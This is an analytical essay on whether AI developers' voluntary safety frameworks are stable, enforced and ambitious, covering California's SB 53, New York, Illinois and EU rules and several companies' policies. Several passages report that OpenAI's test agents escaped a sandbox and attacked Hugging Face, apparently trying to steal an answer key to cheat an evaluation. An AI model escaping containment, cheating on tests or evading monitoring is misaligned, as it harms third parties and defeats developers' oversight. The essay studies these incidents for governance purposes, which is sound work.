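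The committee's powers are also harder to remove than a paragraph in a framework. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in exchange for 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI made these promises to officials who can take it to court, so it probably can't drop them by publishing a new version of its framework.

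But the committee may be too weak to use its powers well. Its members work part-time and have no known staff of their own. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board.

Its hardest test came that July, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of unreleased models in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models' agents, which work through tasks without human direction, got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI that the agents were trying to steal an answer key to cheat on the evaluation.

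OpenAI had some warning. Its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. It realised that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier signs. If nobody had, the committee would not have known to use its power to stop the tests.

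### Employees who report a breach

Employees are more likely than directors to notice a breach, but they take a larger personal risk in reporting it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

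Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some of these people, namely employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior that the company has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so it protects these employees if they report that the company is ignoring its framework.

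The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the act doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, which is how the public learned that OpenAI had neglected its promise of computing power. It also may not cover the job of an engineer who comes across a breach by chance, though the state's general whistleblower law could still help. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

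The public may never see the reports, because the act exempts them from public records law. The attorney general will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Whistleblowers can make a penalty more likely, but someone else has to impose it.

### Customers and investors

Customers could switch to another developer, and a large customer could write a developer's safety promises into its contract. There is little sign that customers have done either in response to a company breaking its framework. A business that uses a model benefits from an early release, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Some large customers also have close ties to the developers. Since its restructuring, OpenAI has appointed two directors whose firms are significant customers, which Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest.

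Investors can sue a company that misled them when it sold them shares. But securities law protects the people who bought the shares, and a company can satisfy it by warning them. Because Anthropic's prospectus includes such a warning, investors would find it hard to sue if the company rewrote its safety policy.

SB 53 gives investors no additional legal remedy. Only the attorney general can sue for its penalties, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage under the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

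### Laws against misleading the public

A company can get into legal trouble for misleading people about whether it is keeping a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has long applied this principle to privacy policies, which companies also write for themselves. Facebook settled with the agency in 2011 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. This is the best precedent for enforcing a safety framework, but the method is slow because the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and then show that the company broke it.

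In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports from autumn 2026 that the agency was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. Florida's Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law, but the complaint concerns harms from ChatGPT, not the company's safety framework.

California's case is much more relevant. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure sandboxes under robust monitoring. He argues that these assurances were misleading because the company did not follow its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards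 were inadequate.

No court has ruled on these claims, but this is probably the closest anyone has come to punishing a frontier developer for breaking a safety promise. The heading of Bonta's complaint names two older laws, not SB 53. One is California's ban on unfair competition, which covers deceptive business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. A court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which could matter more than any fine.

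The unfair competition law limits fines to $2,500 per violation, but the total could be larger because courts can treat each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

The case also shows how a company can slow down an investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that Bonta had begun a formal investigation by the end of August and served a subpoena a month later. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta accuses the company of withholding the details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his description of what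 it handed over: some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state with subpoena powers has this much trouble finding out what happened, the risk of punishment for less spectacular breaches must be low.

Deception law only requires a company's words to match its conduct. Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment, so it deceived nobody about what it now promises. A company can also lower its legal risk by promising less, or by using words too vague to prove false.

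### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 is the first American law to make a developer follow its own safety framework. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Such a company must:

- write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights
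- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification
- publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release of each new model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or about its compliance with the framework

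Penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Legislators also added an exception for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The exception covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a company that sincerely but wrongly believes it is following its framework.

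Some of these duties fix problems with the voluntary promises. Google excused its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. That defence would probably fail under SB 53, which defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating the act at least twice, first over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's defence depended on the model being unable to work independently for long periods, but the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

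The second accusation came in September, when the group claimed that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California has not announced a penalty under SB 53 in either case.

The Hugging Face attack seems to have fallen outside the act's reporting and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The act's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which here would mean a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around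 monitoring can also count, but only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

So hundreds of agents could break into another company without the developer having to tell the state. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, which left out near misses, often the best warning a regulator will get. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August for the law to go further, though an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

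### Enforcement without stability

The act's main weakness in enforcing promises is that it lets the company rewrite them. Suppose a company's framework requires a safeguard before release, and the safeguard isn't ready. Releasing the model anyway would break the law, but if the board first removes the requirement, the company can legally release the model the next day, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

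A company can't excuse a past breach by changing its framework, and the new version must still describe some thresholds and safeguards. The company also can't lie about what it did or why. But it doesn't need anyone to accept its justification for the change, and the act seems to let it follow a new version for a month before publishing it. Under its own stricter policy, Anthropic promises to publish each change by the day it takes effect.

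Brinks and colleagues compare three costs, and SB 53 raises one of them, the cost of breaking a framework, while barely affecting another, the cost of changing it. A company that doesn't want to comply therefore has more reason to rewrite its framework than it had before the law. The law provides enforcement without stability, as Poland's electoral laws did in the 1990s.

That is still better than having neither. Outsiders can hold the company to the current text, and a company that weakens its framework has to explain the change publicly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the act sets a low floor, since a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it when it needs to, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

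Developers can also limit which promises the law enforces by writing a separate document for legal compliance. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the European code of practice, while its older Preparedness Framework remains in force as company policy. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the legal document weaker in several places. It omits the older framework's commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches the critical level in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. The older framework also commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, but under the newer one the company "may solicit and obtain input". The newer framework mostly covers released models, although the Hugging Face attack came from models OpenAI had not released.

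OpenAI acted on its promise to stop by pausing some training and testing when Astra approached the critical level for hacking. But it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before updating the Preparedness Framework to specify the safeguards such a model would need. If restarting broke the older framework, that would not automatically violate SB 53.

Anthropic also keeps its legal duties apart from its voluntary policy, and handles laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks", according to a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its reason is fair, since it defines "catastrophic risk" differently from California. Anthropic means something on the scale of a threat to human existence or global stability, while California's definition starts at about 50 casualties. A company may also be more willing to set ambitious goals if the state can't fine it for missing them.

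The drawback is that the most demanding promises may have the least legal force. Bonta could challenge this separation in two ways, though no court has tested either. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so he could argue that a voluntary policy qualifies whatever the company calls it. He could also use the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company might violate this ban by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy, though not by ignoring the policy without comment.

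### Whether the fines are large enough

For the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers, with revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 17.5 hours of sales. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion:

$1 million ÷ $13 billion ≈ 0.008%, or about 40 minutes of sales.

The maximum fine of $1 million may be less than the cost of keeping the promise. OpenAI took in about $250 million a week in 2025. If holding back a new model costs the company 1% of its revenue during the delay, each week costs $2.5 million, two and a half times the maximum fine. If a company that breaks its framework has a one in five chance of paying the full amount, its expected fine is $200,000, and a week's delay costs more than twelve times as much.

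France's larger parties made a similar calculation about the law on female candidates. Brinks and colleagues quote a conservative party leader: "We prefer to pay fines than lose elections!" Parties in El Salvador, Honduras and Panama can also pay a fine and run male candidates.

The comparison slightly understates the pressure SB 53 puts on companies. The act doesn't say how to count violations, so a breach that lasted for months or affected several models might bring several fines. A lawsuit also hurts a company far more than the penalty alone, through legal fees, embarrassment and lost time, and it can make internal documents public. These consequences probably deter companies more than the fine does, but they depend on the attorney general finding the breach and choosing to sue.

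### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks, and they will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The much tougher bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version that cut the maximum fine by 90%, the same reduction as in California.

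Illinois addresses detection with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Audits could make a bigger difference than higher fines. If they raised the chance of exposing a breach from 10% to 50%, they would deter companies as much as a fivefold increase in the fine, and they would also uncover problems the companies had missed.

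The EU's AI Act differs from all three because its main duty doesn't depend on what a company has promised. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Following the code of practice is a voluntary way to show that they are doing this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, follow it and tell the European Commission's AI Office when they change it. A company that rewrites its framework could still break the Act if the new version leaves serious risks unaddressed. The duty also applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code.

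This gives the European rules some of the stability that the American ones lack, because a company can't repeal the Act. But the code lets companies propose their own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so the Commission would have to show that a company's judgement was inadequate, not just more lenient than before.

The penalties are also much larger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, which would be hard to treat as a business expense. If delaying a model costs $2.5 million a week, a company would have to delay it for three years to lose that much.

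The Commission had not fined any developer under these powers by early December 2026, and no developer is known to have paid a fine in the United States for breaking its own safety framework. The premise has therefore held so far, but it is less certain to hold over the next few years because the European powers are four months old and Bonta's case has barely begun.

### Punishment without a published rule

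On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. This was the harshest measure a government took against a frontier developer that year, and it had nothing to do with frameworks. Anthropic put the models back on the market on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary arrangement to give officials early access to new models, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare concluded that the government was running a licensing system in practice.

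Losing its two best products for nearly three weeks probably cost Anthropic many times the maximum fine under SB 53. The government can clearly punish a developer quickly and severely. But punishment enforces a rule only if people can tell what conduct will bring it on, and the department had published no rule on which abilities or missing safeguards would lead to such an order. A developer could not have protected itself by keeping its safety promises, and could not have known that it would be punished for breaking them.

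This kind of discretion is easy to abuse. Brinks and colleagues describe how anticorruption laws in Latin America for decades tended to catch the government's rivals and former officials, while those in office were mostly safe. Even if the Commerce Department had no such motives, companies that can't tell what the government will punish have good reason to spend their effort on staying friendly with officials, much as Argentina's unions and business leaders once cultivated ties with the army.

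The episode may still have given the White House accord some force. When the six companies signed it in September, they all knew that the government could take a model off the market without a new law, so they might well worry about what would happen if they failed to hire their auditors. That worry could make them comply for as long as the administration cares about the accord, but a later president, or the same one after losing interest, could ignore it without revoking anything.

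## Ambition: how much the promises ask for in the first place

A company could publish a safety promise, honor it for ten years without changing the wording, and still do nothing it wouldn't have done anyway. In Levitsky and Murillo's 2009 table, that promise would fall in the same cell as Mexico's ban on re-election. This is a problem for the argument's first premise, which judges a rule's strength only by its stability and enforcement.

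In their 2019 version of the test, Brinks and colleagues instead measure how far a rule moves the outcome from where it would otherwise have been. They call this distance S:

S = outcome with the rule − outcome without the rule

A rule's ambition is the distance between what it requires and the outcome without it. This is the same S that appeared earlier as the cost of complying, because the burden on people who would rather not change is how far the rule moves them.

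Dividing S by ambition gives the share of the goal achieved, which is roughly what people mean when they ask whether a company kept its word. Brinks and colleagues would use this share to compare identical rules, but otherwise they prefer S. A rule that requires almost no change scores 100% if that small change happens. A rule that requires radical change and produces most of it scores lower, even though it has changed far more.

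### A worked example

Suppose an inspector grades how well companies protect their model weights. The invented scale runs from 0 (anyone could copy the weights) to 5 (even a major state probably couldn't). Company A starts at level 2, promises level 4 and reaches level 3. Company B starts at level 3, promises to stay there and does.

| | Level without the promise | Level promised | Level reached | S | Share of goal |
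|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Company B, if it would have stayed at 3 anyway | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Undefined |
| Company B, if competition would have pulled it down to 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 100% |

Company A has broken its promise and Company B has fully kept its own. But if B would have stayed at level 3 anyway, only A's promise made any weights safer, so counting broken promises would rank the two in the wrong order.

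S doesn't show which company is safer, since both end up at level 3. It also treats every step on the scale as equal, though going from 4 to 5 is probably much harder than going from 1 to 2. The biggest difficulty is that nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise, so S always depends on an estimate.

### Rules that change nothing

Brinks and colleagues call a rule insignificant if everyone obeys it and it lasts, but behaviour would be the same without it. Peru's 1993 constitution, written under President Alberto Fujimori, created a constitutional tribunal with many of the features of a strong court. The legislature then passed a law requiring six of the seven judges to agree before the tribunal could strike down legislation. Any two judges could therefore protect a measure that the legislative majority cared about, and the legislature chose the judges. The tribunal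 could follow all its rules without getting in the government's way.

Consultation laws are a closer parallel to AI safety testing. In the 1990s and early 2000s, most Latin American states passed laws requiring consultation with indigenous communities before mining or drilling began nearby. In Mexico, Peru and elsewhere, the communities had no power to stop a project. The researcher Torres Wong looked at 66 consultations in Bolivia, Mexico and Peru, and all ended in approval.

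Brinks and colleagues think such laws can even have a negative S, because they draw protest into forums that have no power. But some communities got side payments, and the political scientist Tulia Falleti argues that Bolivia's law benefited indigenous people once the government adopted rules for carrying it out. In Colombia, some communities won a real veto with the constitutional court's support.

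A commitment to run safety tests requires little of a company if the results cannot affect a release. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy a model. xAI could therefore run its tests, find a dangerous ability, release the model and still be following its framework.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Its leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results. But a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision, and has delayed models before.

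Some of the 2023 White House promises may also have been insignificant for the companies that signed first. OpenAI was already arranging outside tests of its models when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do so. The promise may still have kept OpenAI from dropping the tests later.

### Promises to keep what already exists

A promise to stay at the current level can achieve a great deal if the company would otherwise have fallen below it. Brinks and colleagues allow for this by noting that some rules are conservative, meaning that they protect the status quo against a future that the rule's makers may fear. If competition would have pulled Company B down to level 1, its promise to stay at 3 has an S of 2, twice that of Company A's more impressive promise.

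In practice we would be unsure whether B would slip. If the chance of it falling to level 1 is *q*, and it would otherwise stay at 3, the expected value of S is 2*q*. B's promise has more effect than A's if *q* is above 50%.

Any company can abuse this argument by saying that things would have been worse without its promise. Brinks and colleagues would look for evidence of real pressure to change. In Chile after Pinochet, for example, the courts sometimes struck down a reformist government's proposals, which suggests the constitution constrained the government more than it would have if nobody had wanted reform.

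Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections is the most important conservative clause in any current framework. Competition puts some pressure on that promise, since a rival without the classifiers could offer a cheaper product that refuses fewer harmless requests. But fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity might keep the classifiers running even without the promise. The promise therefore probably adds some safety, but less than the full value of the safeguards.

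Anthropic's commitment may also lose effect through drift, as attackers get better at jailbreaks. The company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It expects, but does not guarantee, that they will keep ordinary users and small teams from becoming significantly more dangerous. Anthropic could therefore keep its firm promise while the protection got worse.

At the next weapons threshold, which concerns well-funded teams developing new weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses. Its recommendation to the whole industry is much stricter and would probably require security at around level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by states. Anthropic prints its promise and its recommendation in adjacent columns, so readers can see how far the promise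 falls short of what the company thinks the danger calls for.

### Firm duties and promises to try

Anthropic's policy contains obligations of nearly every strength. Some are firm, such as the duties to publish regular risk reports and to let staff raise safety concerns in public. Outsiders could, at least in principle, catch the company breaking either one. The reporting duty also requires something new. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

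In other places Anthropic promises only to try. It will "strive to" avoid lowering the goals in its safety roadmap merely because it can't reach them, and it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. However grand the goal, such a clause is ambitious only if it requires more effort than the company would have made anyway.

Anthropic can also meet some duties in two ways. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep to the description or report any noteworthy departure from it. So it could drop a safeguard and still comply by reporting the change, although the policy adds that the company should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

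It can even be hard to tell which kind of promise one is reading. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic's policy says the company "will" log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and by the models. That would be a demanding duty, but a footnote explains that the column containing this statement only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Some of these are roadmap goals, which the policy says are not hard commitments.

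Vague thresholds also weaken a promise, because they leave it unclear when the duty begins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI, scored eight of twelve companies at 10% or less for numerical thresholds. Many frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount.

OpenAI does better on AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also included a numerical example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The September version refers only to progress substantially faster than historical rates. The same revision widened the range of dangers the framework covers but made it harder to tell when one of the company's duties applies.

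### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies require less of themselves if their rivals are careless. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective, presumably compared with the rival's.

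Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute think conditions like this encourage a race to the bottom, in which one company's lower standard gives others an excuse to lower theirs.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective rules out the simplest version of that race. Suppose two companies have the same clause, and one is at level 4 on the invented scale while the other is at 3. The first may come down, but it has to stay above 3. The second can't come down at all, because its rival is still more careful. If both apply the clause honestly, neither can use it to go below 3, the level where the lower one started.

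If a third developer without any such rule released a dangerous model at level 1, both of the others could still drop to just above 1. DeepSeek, for example, has published no framework. OpenAI would also judge whether its own conditions were met, and it was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last in this form.

Other clauses have fewer safeguards. In the version that SaferAI rated, Meta's strictest duties applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, so they would lapse once a rival released a model with the same ability. Meta would not have to announce or justify anything. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company justify a release partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

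A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous ability is already freely available, a single company that withholds it loses business and prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But every company can use the same reasoning, and small additions to the risk from many developers could add up to a large one.

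Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, the company's duties become stricter if its competitors behave well. Appendix A covers three situations. In the first two, "highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant.
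- **Everyone else is careful.** There is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments of that kind. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

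There is a large gap between the first two situations. If even one careless rival is close behind, Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful, so it has no duty to delay. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first situation may hardly ever arise.

The old policy was also conditional, because of its footnote on competitors without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that in 2023 this escape clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and that the second version broadened it. By their account, Anthropic started with strong safeguards before the 2026 change and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

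If Anthropic knew what its rivals were doing, the two approaches might often lead to the same safeguards. But it concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of the three situations applies. Under the old policy, the stronger safeguards stayed in place when Anthropic was unsure about a rival, whereas now the weaker ones do. Companies reveal so little about their security and internal testing that such doubt will be common, so the new starting point makes the policy substantially less ambitious.

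### What the ratings of frameworks measure

SaferAI's study is the most detailed attempt to grade what frameworks ask for. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. They scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company got no credit for good practices it hadn't written down.

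Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A fairer standard is what AI companies have already written. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the median is 20% and the best available provisions would bring a company to 75%. Most companies could therefore commit to much more without anyone inventing a new safety technique.

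The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 gave safety frameworks a separate grade, under the same four headings.

| Company | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings are similar, although they don't always cover the same documents. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, while the institute's experts graded the company after it had dropped its pause commitment. The experts still ranked its framework first because it was the most detailed, but one reviewer thought that dropping the commitment had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. SaferAI also discloses a possible conflict of interest, because it helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

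Both ratings compare a framework with a good one, whereas Brinks and colleagues compare a rule with what would have happened without it. Neither rating therefore measures S, and the two comparisons can give very different results. Amazon got SaferAI's highest score for security measures, 74%, after filling nearly three pages with details such as the encryption service it uses. That service is one of Amazon's own cloud products, which the company would surely have used without a safety framework.

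Companies outside the leading five also had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company that never expects to build a model capable of helping with a biological attack gives up nothing by promising to stop if it builds one. Although the ratings are good evidence of what outsiders could hold a company to, they are therefore weak evidence of how much its promises have changed what it does.

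### Whether asking for less achieves more

A less ambitious promise is easier to keep and less tempting to rewrite. That is partly why Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's more modest promises of 2026. They add that if the company had retained its pause commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to pretend that its models added little risk.

Whether a lower promise achieves more depends on what a company does when it can't keep a higher one. Suppose a company at level 2 promises level 3, has a 90% chance of getting there, and otherwise stays where it is. The expected gain is 0.9 levels. Now suppose it promises level 5 instead, with a 20% chance of success. If failure means staying at level 2, the expected gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 levels, so the modest promise is better. But if the company reaches level 3 even when it fails, the expected gain is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8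 × 1 = 1.4 levels, so the ambitious promise is better even though the company will probably break it.

The two best cases look more like partial success than giving up. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards after abandoning its plans for the higher levels. When Astra approached the critical level for hacking, OpenAI paused only part of the work it had promised to halt, but it also extended its monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead at about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, the first model the company had placed there.

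OpenAI in this case resembles Company A, which promised level 4 and reached level 3. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the promise, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face attack as another reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI might have done much the same without a framework.

Broken promises also do harm that the arithmetic leaves out. Brinks and colleagues note that even a rule that does a lot of good can lose its legitimacy if people see it broken too often, and the resulting cynicism can make the rule unstable. This risk is a reason not to promise level 5 casually, but it doesn't justify promising only what the company was going to do anyway.

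A company that lowers its promises can improve its record on stability and compliance without making anything safer. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, according to SaferAI. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. It is unclear whether the draft ever applied to Grok 4, but xAI can no longer be found in breach of the thresholds it removed.

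## Whether a weak rule can still be relied on

The fifth premise is that nobody should rely on a rule that is both unstable and poorly enforced. Relying on a company's promise means acting on the hope that the company will keep it, in a way that leaves one worse off if it doesn't. A legislator who shelves a bill because six developers have promised to hire auditors is relying on that promise, while a journalist who reports it is not.

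### The odds that a promise holds when someone needs it

A promise to hold back a dangerous model helps only if it is still in force when such a model arrives and the company then keeps it. The chance of both is a product:

P(holds) = P(still in force) × P(kept, if still in force)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the promise has a 60% chance of surviving until then, and that the company has a 50% chance of keeping it if it does. The chance that the promise holds is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Either number might look tolerable alone, but together they give the promise a 70% chance of failing.

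Some people can still sensibly rely on a promise like that. Let G be what someone gains by relying on a promise that holds, and L what they lose if it fails, both compared with not relying on it. On average, relying pays if

P(holds) > L ÷ (G + L).

If the loss is a quarter of the gain, the promise needs to hold only 20% of the time, so 30% is enough. If the loss is nine times the gain, it needs to hold 90% of the time. The fifth premise is therefore false as a general rule, though it may be true for the people with the most at stake.

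A company's record can make these odds look much better than they are if companies drop promises that become hard to keep. Suppose a company has faced 20 occasions to act on its promises, and keeping them was easy on 16 and hard on four. It kept its promise on all 16 easy occasions. On the four hard ones, it withdrew the promise in advance twice, kept it once and broke it once.

| | Still in force | Kept, of those in force | Held overall |
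|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 occasions | 18 of 20 (90%) | 17 of 18 (94%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| The four costly occasions | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Based on the average, we would expect the next promise to hold 85% of the time. But a pause commitment matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and in those cases promises hold 25% of the time. The real record of AI companies is similar, since most of the promises they have kept required fairly little sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before it had to act on it. There have been too few cases requiring a sacrifice to put real numbers in the bottom row.

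The formula can also be too pessimistic, because a company may do the right thing without being bound to. If a company whose promise has failed would still delay its model one time in five, the chance of a delay rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was voluntary in this way. But anyone who counts on the extra 14 percentage points is relying on the company's leaders, and would have to reassess the odds if they left.

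### Who relies, and for what

Of all those who might rely on a voluntary promise, legislatures need the best odds that it will be kept. A legislature that forgoes a law because of a promise saves the companies some expense and itself some work. If the promise then fails, the public may be harmed, and passing a law could take years. Nothing in the record supports odds near 90% that a company would keep a promise to withhold a model. Legislators can rely on smaller promises at little risk. For example, if they schedule a hearing around a risk report and the report is late, they can move the hearing.

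A developer that holds back because it expects its rivals to do the same has a harder problem, because it needs all of them to keep their commitments. If each of four rivals has a 90% chance of keeping its commitment, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 30% each, it is below 1%. The rivals' decisions probably aren't independent. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that others will treat its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. Linked decisions make it more likely that all the commitments will hold at once, but they also mean that one company's retreat can lead the rest to retreat.

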